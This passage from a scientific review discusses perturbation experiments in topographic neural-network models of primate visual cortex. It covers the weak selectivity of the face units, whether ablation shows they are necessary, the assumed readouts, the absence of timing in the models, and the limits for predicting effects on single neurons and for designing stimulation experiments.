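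These effects are large for units with such weak preferences. The 339 units in the model's face region had a d′ of only 0.36, while Afraz, Kiani and Esteky counted a site in monkey cortex as face-selective only if its d′ was above 1. A group of slightly selective units can evidently have a large effect on behaviour, at least when an experimenter raises or lowers the activity of all of them together.

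AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the face units are necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. The evidence for necessity is less direct than this conclusion suggests. Subtracting the face pattern can push activity to levels that no image produces, so some of the damage may be what Li and Janson called spoofing. Replacing the units' activity with its mean would be a stricter test.

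The experiment is also of little use for predicting the effects of electrodes or injections, because the researchers chose units by their selectivity and didn't perturb everything within a certain distance. They acknowledge that the same kind of intervention is possible in networks without a layout. A simulated injection centred on the face cluster would also affect any unselective units there and miss face units elsewhere, so it could have a weaker and less specific effect.

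### What an explicit readout adds to a selectivity map

A selectivity map shows which sites respond more to faces, but not how much stimulating one of them will change behaviour. To predict that from the map, a researcher has to assume something about how later stages use the activity, and this assumption usually goes unstated. A network model includes a specific readout, so it predicts an effect for each site, task and image, including tasks unrelated to the site's preferred category. Experimenters can then test these predictions.

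But the readout in these models is still an assumption. Schrimpf and colleagues used a trained classifier, while Mehrer and colleagues measured the similarity between activity patterns. Neither group measured how the monkey's brain combines the signals. Some monkeys in DeAngelis and Newsome's experiment seemed to ignore columns that another monkey used, and a single fixed readout can't describe all of these monkeys. If a prediction fails, the fault could lie in the readout, the perturbation module, the layout or the match between network and brain.

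The models also leave out time. Mehrer and colleagues' networks process each image in a single pass, so stimulation has the same effect 25 milliseconds after an image appears as it does at 75 milliseconds. In Afraz, Kiani and Esteky's monkeys, the timing determined whether stimulation had much effect. When part of LIP is silenced, the brain seems to switch to other neurons within hundreds of trials, which a fixed readout can't do. These models therefore predict the immediate effect of losing a signal and will tend to overestimate the effect once an animal has had time to compensate.

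The models can't yet establish much about single neurons. Mehrer and colleagues matched places on the sheet to electrodes that each record several neurons, and the best match explained only 27% of the variation in the recordings. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular cell. A researcher can ablate one unit and measure the effect on the network's choices, but the result could differ in another network that predicts the same recordings equally well.

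Models fitted directly to recorded neurons may do better. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) modelled activity in the mouse cortex with recurrent networks, whose units influence each other over time, in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. They propose using the model's gradients to choose a few dozen neurons to stimulate within a short window, which resembles attribution in language models. Holographic stimulation could test this method by stimulating the neurons with the largest gradients and, for comparison, an equal number of the most selective ones.
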